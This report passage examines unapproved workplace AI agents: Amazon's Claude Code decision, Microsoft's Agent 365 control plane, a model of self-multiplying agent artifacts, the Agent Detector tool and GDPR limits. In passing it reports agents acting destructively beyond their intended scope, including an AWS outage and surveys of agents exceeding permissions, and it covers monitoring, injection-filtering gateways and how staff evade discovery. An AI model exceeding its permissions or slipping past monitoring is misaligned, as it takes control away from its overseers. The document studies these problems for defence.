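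In early May, Amazon gave way and let its engineers use Claude Code and Codex, as Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* on May 7. Both would run through Bedrock, so Amazon kept control of the connection to the models. In October, Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced a revised job guideline for software engineers that puts the outcome of their work above the choice of tools. The guideline describes what Amazon expects of engineers but does not permit them to install whatever they like.

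### When a complaint can replace a workaround

An engineer who secretly installs Claude Code risks discipline but gets it today, while one who asks may get it months later, along with everyone else, or not at all. Asking is more attractive when people can manage without the tool while they wait, expect an answer and feel safe being seen to ask.

Amazon's engineers were fairly well placed on all three. They had Kiro and could apply to use Claude Code. With about 1,500 supporters in the thread, no single person stood out. Their argument also mattered to the company's sales. At the energy company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, by contrast, some employees had stopped expecting anything to come of their reports.

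The thread also showed Amazon which tool people wanted and what they objected to in the official one, which a network log would not have shown. Valere's employee was also open about OpenClaw, and the company banned it within hours. The ban may have been right, but staff who see that mentioning a tool gets it banned may keep quiet about the next one.

The complaints may not be why Amazon changed its policy. Amazon had reversed its earlier label on Claude Code in response to a reporter's question, and it had large business deals with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The news reports also leave out how many engineers applied for approval, how long they waited, and whether any used Claude Code without approval, as someone who signs a petition for a tool might already be doing.

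Amazon's figures on Kiro don't show which tools engineers preferred. In May, it reported that 83% of them were using Kiro, but some may have used it because it was the tool they were allowed to use. Amazon also had a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald. Some employees reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use, which Amazon shut down on May 29, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

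### OpenClaw and Amazon side by side

| | OpenClaw at work | Claude Code at Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an alternative | Often no approved agent with the same reach | Kiro, and Claude Code with approval |
| Visibility to the employer | Low, especially on personal computers | High for the demand; unknown for any secret use |
| Speed of response | Some bans within hours; official workplace version in pilots after ten months | Approval about three months after the February protest |
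| Outcome | Bans, isolated machines and pilots; continued use unknown | Both rival tools allowed through Bedrock |

The comparison makes Amazon look somewhat better than it should, because its decision was easier. Claude Code did much the same job as a tool the company already permitted, and Amazon could supply it through its own service. OpenClaw needed access to mailboxes, chats and files, and its add-on directory contained many malicious entries. Approving it in February would have been reckless, even if a company had taken three months to decide and staff had asked for it.

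Amazon also faced demand for something like OpenClaw, and met it with MeshClaw, an agent that could sort emails, work in Slack and start releasing new code. Amazon said that thousands of employees used it every day. Several employees told the Financial Times that they worried about the security of agents acting on a user's behalf. An employer that supplies an approved agent has a say over its permissions, but someone still has to set them correctly. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes how a person at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, gave an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

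Approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching. In August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that a failed project using Claude had cost Amazon $1.8 million and that nobody had noticed the spending for nearly five months.

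## Central control planes for agents

Amazon let its engineers use rival coding agents but ran them through its own service. An agent control plane extends that idea to every agent an employer knows about, with one register and one set of permissions. Microsoft launched a control plane called Agent 365 in May 2026, and by November organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it. Neither that total nor two industry surveys show whether companies now have fewer unapproved agents. Older research on shadow IT suggests that central control can reveal hidden systems, but also that staff build their own systems when the IT department is slow or distant.

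### One agent from request to retirement

Suppose the clerk who answers suppliers' complaints uses Agent Builder, a tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, to build an agent that drafts the replies, and colleagues want to use it too. Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026) explains that the clerk can now submit the agent to the IT administrators, who can offer it to the whole organisation or to a chosen group. Previously, sharing an agent widely required a workaround or an administrator's direct help.

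The administrator checks what the agent can do, which data it reads and what permissions it has, then publishes or rejects it. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes this process for Microsoft but gives no typical waiting time. The wait presumably depends on the employer, since one administrator might approve a simple agent in minutes, while a committee that meets monthly could take weeks.

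The clerk may have to wait more than once, because every update needs a new submission and another review, according to Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder*. If the clerk corrects a mistake in the agent, colleagues won't get the correction until an administrator approves it.

Programmers who build agents with other tools have more to do. Microsoft tells them to fill in a name of no more than 30 characters, a description, a version number and developer details, publish the agent, and then create a working copy. According to Microsoft, employees who only want one of its own agents could simply request it in the store from July 2026, even if their employer had not made it available.

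Most of the remaining steps are automatic or handled by administrators. The registry records the agent's owner, permissions, tools and use. An agent can also have its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins. The company's records can then show which actions were the agent's and which were the clerk's, and an administrator can block the agent without locking out the clerk.

Each agent identity has a sponsor, an employee who answers for its access. If the clerk is the sponsor and leaves the company, someone else has to take over. *Microsoft Agent 365* (Heil, 2026) reported that when Agent 365 launched, owners of older agents had to rebuild or republish them to give them an identity.

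Administrators then set the agent's permissions, using templates if they want the same rules for many agents. They can also allow or block a tool across the organisation. If they block the tool that sends email, the clerk's agent may still be able to draft replies, but the clerk will have to send them or ask for the tool.

A network gateway can check the agent's traffic to block websites, filter files and look for hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. On employees' computers, this works only if the employer has installed Microsoft's network software. The clerk doesn't have to do anything unless the gateway blocks something the agent needs.

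The system also logs how people use the agent. On some platforms, the log includes what they asked, what the agent did and which tools it used. The company's lawyers can search conversations with agents, and compliance staff can look for inappropriate ones. The clerk doesn't have to do anything for this logging to happen either, but the records may include the clerk's own questions.

When the clerk no longer needs the agent, an administrator can block it, give it to a new owner or delete it. Microsoft says deletion permanently removes the agent from the inventory, along with its files. In May, Microsoft was still planning rules to expire inactive agents automatically, so retiring one depended on somebody noticing that it was no longer used.

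Other companies' platforms may have their own registries and controls. A sales team might build agents in Salesforce's Agentforce, a data team in Databricks and programmers in Amazon Bedrock, so the IT department would have three consoles to check. Agent 365 can copy the records from all three into its own registry without changes to the agents' code. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that agents from these and other connected platforms, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, would also get an Entra identity automatically. The actions an administrator can then take still vary by platform.

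### Agents outside its view

Registration covers only agents that somebody submits or that arrive through a connected platform. To find others, Agent 365 uses Microsoft's security and device-management software. Microsoft (2026) started with OpenClaw on Windows, showing administrators which devices ran it and letting them block common ways of running it. It planned to add GitHub's command-line agent and Claude Code next. By November, Microsoft had added more ways to discover and contain agents on employees' computers.

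The table shows what an administrator could expect to see. Microsoft describes what the system covers, so the gaps are inferences from that.

| Where the agent runs | What the administrator sees |
|---|---|
| One of Microsoft's own agent platforms | A registry entry and records of use |
| A connected platform from another company | A registry entry, with more or less detail depending on the platform |
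| A company computer, as a product the software recognises | The agent and the device it runs on |
| A company computer, as a home-made script | Perhaps its network traffic, but not necessarily that it is an agent |
| An employee's own account on an unconnected platform | No registry entry |
| A home computer or personal phone | Nothing on the device itself |

A copy of OpenClaw that the clerk runs at home and connects to the company's Slack would be in the bottom row. An administrator could still cancel its access in Slack, but would have to know to look there.

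Finding an agent does not bring it under control either. In May, according to Heil, an administrator had to add each discovered agent to the management system by hand. An employer that found 300 agents in its first week would have to make 300 decisions while staff waited for them. The automatic identities announced in November reduce this work for agents on connected platforms, but the company still has to decide whether to allow an agent that somebody installed on a laptop.

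### Why the number could fall or rise

A control plane changes both the cost of asking for permission and the risk of not asking. Suppose that an agent would save the clerk *v* hours a day and that approval takes *w* working days. Waiting then costs the clerk *w* × *v* hours. If the clerk goes ahead without approval, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is how bad the punishment would be, measured in hours of work the clerk would give up to avoid it. A clerk who considered nothing else would wait for approval only if

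*w* × *v* < *p* × *F*.

In this invented example, the agent saves half an hour a day, approval takes 15 working days, and the clerk would give up 20 hours to avoid punishment. Setting up the agent to run at home takes an extra hour.

| The clerk's choice | Chance of being caught | Cost to the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | – | 7.5 hours |
| Use the work laptop, before discovery software | 10% | 2 hours |
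| Use the work laptop, after discovery software | 50% | 10 hours |
| Use a home computer | 2% | 1.4 hours |

Discovery software makes running the agent on the work laptop a worse choice for the clerk than waiting for approval, but running it on the home computer is still the best option. Waiting would be better only if approval took less than three working days. In this example, discovery without quick approval leads the clerk to run an unapproved agent at home, where it is harder for the company to find.

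Real employees don't work out the odds this way, and many would also care about the suppliers' data. Someone with a deadline tomorrow may not be able to wait even three days. But the example shows why the same product could have opposite effects at two companies if one answered requests on the same day and the other took a month.

Each way that a control plane might change the number of unapproved agents should leave different evidence.

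| Mechanism | Likely effect | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A quick approved route | Fewer | Staff register agents they were already running, and more do so where reviews are faster |
| Ready-made connections | Fewer | Staff disconnect their own agents once an approved one can reach the same systems |
| Discovery | Fewer | Agents disappear from company computers, and no more turn up elsewhere |
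| Delay | More | Teams that do similar work have more unapproved agents if their approvals take longer |
| A narrower choice of tools | More | Unapproved agents mostly do things that administrators have blocked in approved ones |
| Dislike of being watched | More | Staff keep using a personal agent for tasks that an equally good approved agent could do, and fewer do so where managers cannot read the logs |
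| Displacement | No change in the total, but harder to find | After a block, more outside agents obtain access to company accounts |

Ready-made connections could matter a lot, because much of OpenClaw's appeal was that it worked across email, files and chat. Microsoft says that agents from partners such as Zendesk work with Agent 365 without any integration work by the IT department. It also began offering cloud computers on which agents can work under company rules, at first only in the United States. An employee who wants to run an agent overnight could use one of these instead of a laptop at home.

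The price could limit who gets approved access to agents. Agent 365 costs $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, unless the employer buys it as part of a larger package. A firm with 200 employees who all use agents would pay $36,000 a year, or $9,000 if it licensed only 50 of them. Heil points out that Microsoft's terms forbid sharing a licence to save money, so the other 150 might have no approved way to use the agents.

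Employees might avoid an approved agent because it is monitored, even if it is fast and capable. Microsoft's November additions let business leaders, as well as IT and security staff, see AI use and spending. A third of the office workers in PagerDuty's survey said they would hide AI use to avoid scrutiny from managers. Those workers might prefer a personal agent to one whose use their managers can see. Resentment of monitoring may add to this, although the diary study of remote workers only loosely supports that idea.

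An employer could easily think unapproved agents are gone when staff have only moved them out of view. Suppose a company starts with 100 unapproved agents, 60 on work computers where the new software can detect them and 40 in places it can't. The owners of the 60 register 35, stop using 10 and move 15 to their homes. The administrator's screen now shows no unapproved agents, but there are still 55. That is a big improvement on 100, but if slow approvals also led staff to set up 50 new agents at home, the total would rise to 105 and the screen would still show none.

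The company would need a count from outside the control plane to tell these outcomes apart. It could check which outside apps have access to its accounts, look for AI subscriptions in expense claims, and survey staff anonymously. None of these checks would find every agent, but they would find some that had moved outside the control plane.

### What companies report about their agents

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry group, announced that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents running in their systems. The figure came from a survey commissioned by the agent-security company Token Security. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the survey drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Of these, 68% said they had strong visibility of their agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown ones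 in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once.

If the same people answered both questions, at least half of the sample claimed strong visibility and had also found agents they did not know about. Some may have been overconfident. Others may have had good visibility because they had looked for agents and found them. A company that never searches will discover no unknown agents, so the 82% does not measure how badly companies control agents.

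The headline also differs slightly from the survey answers. An agent that a company discovered last summer is no longer unknown, and the company may have approved or removed it before the survey. The company may well have other agents it has not found, but respondents could not count those.

In the same survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 61% of that group had data exposed, or about 40% of all respondents. At least a third of the sample must have both claimed strong visibility and had an incident, but an incident can involve an approved agent that everyone knows about. For example, better discovery of agents would not have prevented the outage at Amazon Web Services.

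Zenity, which also sells agent security, commissioned a different Cloud Security Alliance survey that found a lower incident rate of 47%. That survey also found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Both sponsors benefit if companies worry about their agents, but the 18-point gap in incident rates may reflect different samples or definitions. Together the surveys are reasonable evidence that many companies have trouble with agents, though they are weak support for any estimate of how many agents are unapproved.

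Neither survey result compares companies with and without a control plane. Token Security's survey took place in January, before Agent 365 was on general sale, so it could not measure that product's effect. It could serve as a rough baseline if someone repeated it with the same companies and asked when each adopted a control plane.

Microsoft's count of 50 million registered agents has a different weakness, because it doesn't show whether the number of unapproved agents is falling. The registry covers agents built by Microsoft, its customers and other companies, and it can import agents from connected platforms. Some of the 50 million may be agents that staff had been running without permission, which would be good news. Others may be new agents that employees built because the approved route had become easy. The total would grow in both cases, even if unapproved agents were multiplying at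 the same time.

### When IT departments centralised before

Companies have been trying to bring employees' own systems under central control for decades. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic works on the subject, published between 2000 and 2018. It separates shadow IT, which is hidden, from business-managed IT, which a department runs with the IT department's knowledge. Under this definition, a hidden system stops being shadow IT once the company finds it and lets the department keep running it.

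The table shows how many of the works mentioned some of the causes.

| Cause | Share of works that mention it |
|---|---|
| The IT department and the business do not understand each other's needs | 41% |
| The official systems fall short | 41% |
| The IT department is slow | 21% |
| Rules against staff's own systems are missing or weak | 12% |
| Departments have lost power over their own work | 4% |

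These percentages measure what researchers wrote about, so the 21% figure does not mean that slow IT causes 21% of shadow IT. Most of the works were qualitative, 22 had no empirical data, and only five used experiments. They are more useful for explaining how a slow IT department leads people to build their own systems than for estimating how often this happens.

An IT department with too many requests ranks them, and a small team's request may stay near the bottom for months. Buying software also takes a long time, and some companies require extensive documentation even for a small trial. After several such delays, departments may stop trusting the IT department and stop asking. A company could cause the same problem with agents by putting them all through the same review, whether they draft letters or pay invoices.

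Centralisation can also give employees a new motive to build their own systems. When some companies replaced departments' separate systems with a single one for accounts, stock and orders, the departments lost control of how they worked. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, building their own system gave employees a way to "gain back some control". Only 4% of the works they reviewed mention loss of power, so this motive may be uncommon, or researchers may rarely have asked about it.

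Other findings in the review favour central action. Weak rules can encourage shadow IT, and monitoring can reveal hidden systems, though employees may bypass it. Haag and colleagues found that people who used shadow systems rated the mandatory system as highly for usefulness as other people did. This suggests that providing a good approved agent may not be enough to make staff give up their own.

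Discovery is useful only if the company then makes a sensible decision about what it found. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, traced what happened to 27 shadow systems after companies found them. They held 35 interviews with 29 people, mostly in 2015 and 2016, about systems at 17 organisations based in Germany or Switzerland.

| What the company did with the system | Number |
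|---|---|
| Shut it down without a replacement | 4 |
| Replaced it with another system | 11 |
| Moved it to the IT department | 4 |
| Left it with the department that had built it | 8 |

In 23 of the 27 cases, people still had a system for the task afterwards. The hidden systems had mostly been doing work the company needed. If the same is true of unapproved agents, an employer that simply blocks one will usually leave someone without a tool for work they still have to do.

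At a recycling firm, a local subsidiary wanted computers in its trucks to plan routes. The IT department had no such system and lacked the resources and the will to build one, so the subsidiary hired a consultant. The equipment soon became outdated and the software developer went bankrupt. By the time the IT department got involved, the system was already in the trucks. The firm shut it down and did not immediately replace it. The distant IT department had neither prevented the project nor been involved early enough to point out its weaknesses.

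An IT services firm handled a similar problem better. An employee had built a database to help plan the firm's IT projects, but its data were unreliable and nobody else could maintain it. The firm replaced it and involved the employee in building the new version. The employee was willing to share what they knew because the firm had not treated them as a culprit.

Trust of this kind was rare in the study. Fürstenau and colleagues found six recurring patterns covering 22 of the systems. Of those, 18 came from places where the department and the IT staff distrusted each other. Where IT was distant or overloaded, departments often kept their systems even after they were discovered. In some other cases, IT replaced a system in what the researchers call a "hostile takeover". The distrust remained, and employees who have lost a system that way have a good reason to hide the next one.

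The study cannot show whether central control increased or reduced the number of shadow systems. All 27 had already come to light, and the researchers could include only those that people were willing to discuss. Most accounts each came from a single person. An AI agent is quicker to install than a truck computer, so a review that was fast enough in 2015 may now be too slow.

### Monitoring that does not depend on registration

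AI companies have a similar problem with the agents they run, but they control much more of the equipment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models for unauthorised behaviour. Probes check a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and an investigating agent examine what it did, and people respond to the findings. OpenAI applies this monitoring to every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and to every run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

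A company that runs such jobs on its own computers can build monitoring into the system that starts them. Researchers then don't have to register each run themselves, so they can't forget to, and complying takes no extra time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring of internally deployed models, so the checks continue after training. However, outside testers have found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

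OpenAI built this system mainly to catch models that misbehave, whereas the clerk's employer also needs to find agents that people have not reported. The system's coverage depends on work passing through OpenAI's own infrastructure. An ordinary employer could get some of the same benefit by supplying AI models through a single company service, as Amazon does with Bedrock. Every agent that used the service would appear in its logs, including a short script that nobody had thought to register. The logs would not include an agent that the clerk ran at home using a separate model account they paid for themselves.

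## A model of how unapproved agents multiply, and a tool that looks for them

An agent can write scripts, schedule them and set up further agents, so a company's stock of unapproved tools might keep growing even after employees stop installing them. Canale and Soulis put this idea into an equation in November 2026. They also built a program that searches Windows computers for agents and tells the people running those agents about the company's AI policy. The equation shows what would make unapproved tools multiply, but nobody has measured whether they do. The program raised no false alarms in a small test, but scanning once an hour will miss many agents that run only briefly.

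### From one agent to many

Canale and Soulis count "artifacts", such as unapproved scripts, automations, software packages and connections between systems. The clerk's agent, for example, might write a macro that sorts invoices, then schedule a daily job that sends new complaints to a language model and acts on the answers. The macro can only sort invoices, but the daily job is itself an agent, so it might write another script next week without the clerk asking for one.

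The equation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | Share of artifacts that the company removes or people abandon each month | 0.15 or 0.05 |
| *φ* | Share of artifacts that are agents | Not given separately |
| *σ* | New artifacts that each of those agents creates in a month | Not given separately |
| *σφ* | New artifacts each month for every existing one | 0.10 |
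| *ρ* | New artifacts that each employee with an unapproved agent creates in a month | 0.5 |

Suppose that a company has *X*ₜ artifacts in month *t*, and that *A*ₜ of its employees use unapproved agents. During the month, *δX*ₜ artifacts disappear, existing agents create *σφX*ₜ more, and employees create *ρA*ₜ. The next month's stock is therefore

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × *X*ₜ + *ρ* × *A*ₜ.

The same equation fits older kinds of shadow IT without *σφ*, because an Excel macro doesn't create more macros. The stock then always levels off once everyone who wants such tools has them.

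### When the growth stops

With agents, the stock levels off only if *σφ* is smaller than *δ*, meaning that artifacts disappear faster than they create new ones. If all *N* employees use agents, it stops changing when the number that disappear equals the number of new ones:

*δX* = *σφX* + *ρN*.

Dividing by *N* and rearranging gives a steady level of *ρ* / (*δ* − *σφ*) artifacts per employee. When *δ* is 0.15, this level is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10 artifacts per employee. The table applies the example to a firm with 200 employees that already has 2,000 artifacts.

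| During one month | *δ* = 0.15 | *δ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts at the start | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Removed or abandoned | 300 | 100 |
| Created by existing agents | 200 | 200 |
| Created by employees | 100 | 100 |
| Artifacts at the end | 2,000 | 2,200 |

In the last column, *σφ* is larger than *δ*, so the stock grows without limit. Once it is large, it doubles about every 14 months. Raising *δ* to 0.15 stops the growth, but the firm still ends up with ten times as many artifacts per employee as in Canale and Soulis' example of ordinary shadow IT. They conclude that an employer also has to reduce the number of new artifacts, for example by supplying approved tools or giving agents fewer permissions.

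The threshold does not depend on how many people use unapproved agents. If an approved tool halved that number, the steady level would fall from 10 artifacts per employee to 5. But if *σφ* were larger than *δ*, the existing artifacts would keep multiplying even after every employee had stopped using agents. That is implausible in a real company, because whoever pays for the language model would eventually cancel the account.

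Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their model is linear, so it produces exponential growth above the threshold by construction. They also acknowledge that it leaves out limits such as employees' attention, computing budgets and the number of useful tasks. They chose the parameter values to show the possible patterns, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold.

They also know of no measurement of *σ*. The evidence they cite is mostly about what people do with agents. Data from the computing environments of nearly 10,000 developers showed that about half had installed at least one server that connects agents to tools or data. In a McKinsey survey, almost one in three respondents said their organisation had passed up a software purchase because its own staff could build the product with coding agents. These figures make a high *ρ* plausible, but they don't show how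 often the things agents create go on to create others. A company could start to measure this by recording whether a person or another automation set up each new script or scheduled job.

Even with good measurements, the number of artifacts would be a poor guide to risk, because the model counts a macro that sorts invoices the same as an agent that can send email from a clerk's account.

### What displacement does to the model

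An agent control plane could raise *δ* by helping administrators find and remove artifacts. Canale and Soulis did not model one, so the extension below is a separate illustration with invented numbers. People abandon 2% of all artifacts each month, and the company removes another 18% of those it can see. If *v* is the share it can see, then

*δ* = 0.02 + 0.18*v*.

The other values stay the same. The last column of the table shows the case where there are no artifacts at the start and every employee uses agents from the first month.

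| Share the company can see | Share retired each month | Steady level per employee | Level after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 14.6% | About 11 | 9 |
| 50% | 11% | 50 | 15 |
| 40% | 9.2% | None; grows without limit | 21 |

The threshold is about 44% visibility. The company might not notice crossing it, because the stock of artifacts grows slowly on either side. With 50% visible, the stock would take decades to approach 50 artifacts per employee.

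Displacement can cancel the benefit of removing artifacts faster. Suppose a company can see 70% of its artifacts, then adopts a control plane that lets it remove 25% of the visible ones each month instead of 18%. Some staff respond by running their agents at home, and the visible share falls to 50%. The share of all artifacts that disappear each month barely changes, from 14.6% to 14.5%, so the steady level stays at about 11 per employee. But the number administrators can see falls from 7.6 per employee to 5.6. They would conclude that they had removed about a quarter of the artifacts, when the total had risen slightly.

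The formula may also be too optimistic, because it treats artifacts as if they moved in and out of view. If a hidden artifact stays hidden, only abandonment removes it, so it lasts 50 months on average, compared with five months for a visible one. At 0.10 new artifacts a month, a hidden artifact creates five successors and a visible one half a successor. The stock levels off only if artifacts create fewer than one successor each on average. About 89% of new artifacts would have to be visible for that to happen, rather than the 44% the formula gives, even if hidden artifacts were no more likely than visible ones to create hidden successors.

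Canale and Soulis cite a study by the security company Snyk, in which security teams saw about a third of their organisation's AI footprint. That is below both thresholds, but it does not show that unapproved agents are multiplying anywhere, because Snyk studied users of its own discovery product and every other number in this example is invented.

### A program that looks for agents

Canale and Soulis' program, Agent Detector, is free and open source. An employer installs it on company laptops, where it scans for agents after each login and then every hour. Each scan takes about a sixth of a second and does not read prompts, conversations or the contents of files.

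Searching for suspicious behaviour also flags ordinary software. Canale and Soulis explain why with "behavioural twins", two copies of the same script that behave identically except that one contacts an AI model and the other contacts, say, a library of software packages. A detector that looks only at the pattern of connections and commands must flag both or neither.

Agent Detector therefore tries to identify the service at the other end of a connection. It compares connections with a catalogue of 184 AI service entries and checks whether the program making the connection also runs commands. It separately looks for installed files, settings and other signs of 39 known tools.

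The test used 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of them behavioural twins. The agents contacted AI services with an invalid key, so they never received an answer from a model. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one computer and counted a program as detected if the method flagged it in most runs.

| Method | Agents detected, out of 12 | Harmless programs wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
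|---|---|---|
| Names of known products | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow rule based on behaviour | 9 | 4 |
| Broad rule based on behaviour | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Detection by product name was bound to score zero, because none of the artificial agents was a known product. The comparison with the two behaviour rules is more informative, because both rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation, while Agent Detector distinguished the twins from the agents.

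The perfect score overstates how well the program works. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it missed one of them every time it ran with administrator rights. An earlier version had wrongly flagged one harmless program and missed agents that used certain AI services. Canale and Soulis corrected these faults after seeing the results, so those cases no longer show how the program handles something new. The test also included only nine harmless programs. Even if they were a random sample, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

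### Agents that a scan misses

Most of the program's gaps come from timing. In the main test, it scanned seconds after each agent started. For several large AI services, the computer's record of which service an agent contacted expires within one to five minutes. An hourly scan would therefore usually fail to identify a home-made agent that had been connected to one of these services for longer than that.

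In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis scanned for an agent that connected only intermittently and detected it in 15 of 40 scans (38%). If each scan had the same independent chance, eight hourly scans would catch such an agent at least once on about 98% of the days when it worked for the full eight hours. But hourly scanning has only about a 1 in 360 chance of coinciding with an agent that runs for ten seconds a day.

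The program also misses agents that use an AI service it cannot identify and agents that never run on a company laptop. The catalogue goes out of date quickly. OpenClaw, for example, appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed it. Until someone adds an entry for a new agent, only the general rules can find that agent.

The program can also make the opposite mistake and count a tool as used when it is only running. On the test computer, it correctly reported the status of all nine AI tools on a checklist. But when run with administrator rights, it also listed as active two background services that run whether or not anyone uses their applications. An employer that added up such findings would overstate how many staff use agents.

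### Telling users instead of stopping them

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window on the employee's screen but doesn't block or remove anything. The window lists the tools, marks each as approved or not, and gives a link to the policy and a contact address. The employee has to tick a box before closing it, and the company records this. Ticking the box does not give permission to use the agent, so the notice comes back after every scan for as long as the agent is there.

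Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this design. They expect blocking to push people towards personal devices, where the company would lose even its partial view. They also think that most people with unapproved agents mean well and that many do not know there is a policy. Finally, companies already have software that can block programs, and that software could use the detector's findings.

The best evidence that a message sent promptly can change behaviour comes from a hospital. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) followed 444 staff at a large academic medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission or a work reason. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night, saying it had identified the access and that such access violated privacy. The other 225 received no email, and nobody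 faced discipline until the trial was over. Over the seven-month study, four of the people who were emailed (2%) accessed records without permission again, compared with 90 of those who were not (40%).

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the write-up has some oddities. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised, yet say they chose the recipients at random. Their methods section also mentions a test on Medicaid costs, which have nothing to do with the study. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

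The result may not carry over to AI agents. Staff who look up a relative's records can stop without falling behind at work, but a clerk who removes an agent still has to answer the complaints. Hospital staff also had no other way to open the records, while the clerk could run the same agent at home. The email may have worked mainly because it told people someone was watching. If so, a notice about agents might encourage the clerk to move the agent out of sight, just as a block might.

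A notice is most likely to help people who did not know the rule. People who already believe they are breaking policy, like many in PagerDuty's survey, need an approved tool that does the job. The contact address may be the most useful part of the notice for them, if someone answers quickly.

Repetition could also weaken the effect. An employee who keeps an unapproved agent through a 40-hour week would see about 40 notices, and the people who tested Anthropic's coding agent became less likely to reject a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. The hospital sent its email once, right after the event. Canale and Soulis recognise the risk of fatigue and leave it to future field studies to find how often the notice should appear. Nobody has tested whether the notice leads people to remove an agent, ask for an approved one or just tick the box.

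### What European employers owe the staff they monitor

A program that scans employees' laptops is a form of monitoring, even if it never reads their messages. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly findings can add up to a record of when a person works with an agent. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies. The employer must have a legal basis, collect no more data than the purpose requires and tell staff about the collection. If the monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, the employer must also assess its impact beforehand. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs such an assessment.

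Asking employees to agree to monitoring is rarely enough. In a 2017 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, explained that employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Ticking the box on the notice records that a person received information, but does not count as consent. A private employer would usually rely instead on its legitimate interest in protecting its systems, and would have to show that the monitoring is necessary and that it has chosen the least intrusive method.

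In France, employers must also tell employees about a system before using it to collect personal information about them. Employers with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council before introducing the system. CNIL, the French data protection authority, suggests telling staff through a memo, the intranet or a letter with their payslip. The pop-up notice comes too late to meet the duty to tell staff in advance, because it appears after the scan. Canale and Soulis recommend a trial period without pop-ups to find false alarms, but the employer would still have to tell staff before scanning began.

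In December 2024, CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the company's software logged any period of 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, and that two cameras continuously recorded images and sound. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the software also took regular screenshots of home workers' computers, and the company breached its duties to inform staff and to assess the impact of the surveillance, among others. Agent Detector collects far less, but an employer that used its hourly findings to judge how hard people work would be moving toward the same kind of surveillance.

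In its 2017 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party also argued that if an employer can prevent a prohibited use by blocking certain websites, it should do that instead of continuously monitoring all communications. More generally, it gave prevention much more weight than detection. This is in some tension with Canale and Soulis' preference for informing people, since blocking a known agent may require less information about staff than scanning all year. A scan is easier to justify for home-made agents, because no list of blocked products can cover them.

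The opinion also describes a warning that comes earlier than Agent Detector's. If software detects possible protected data in an outgoing email, it should warn the sender before the email leaves and let them cancel it. The clerk would then learn about the problem in time to avoid it, whereas an hourly scan could find the agent almost an hour after it had sent the supplier's details.

These rules may change. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that existing EU law leaves gaps and that a planned Quality Jobs Act should ban intrusive surveillance. At the end of November, the responsible commissioner hoped the European Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Proposed changes to the GDPR could weaken workers' data rights, according to a trade union institute's study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder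 to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

Privacy law also limits how many hidden agents an employer can detect. The Article 29 Working Party warned that software for scanning employees' own devices could access everything on them, and said that employers should not, in principle, access the parts presumed private. An employer therefore can't simply install a detector on the clerk's home computer, and *v* will stay below 100% wherever staff run agents at home.

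## What the evidence implies for deployment controls

An employer cannot see every agent, so it needs controls that most staff will follow even when nobody is watching. The table lists eight design choices drawn from the cases. The evidence for most of these is moderate or weak, because few of the studies compared similar workplaces with and without a control.

| Choice | Supporting case | Strength of support | Sign that it is failing |
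|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a good tool before blocking others | Netskope's customers, where the share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% | Moderate for the share; weak for the number of people, which probably rose | Staff with managed accounts still use personal ones for work |
| Keep blocks few and specific | Samsung, which replaced a general chatbot ban with rules about accounts | Weak; no figures on obedience under either policy | Requests for exceptions pile up |
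| Sort agents by what they can reach and do | Coding agents, whose users approved nearly every prompt | Moderate evidence against asking about everything; little that tiers work better | Spot checks find low-tier agents that can pay or delete |
| Set a time limit on review | The energy company, where staff borrowed logins while they waited for access | Moderate; interviews at two companies | Reviewers meet the limit by sending requests back unread |
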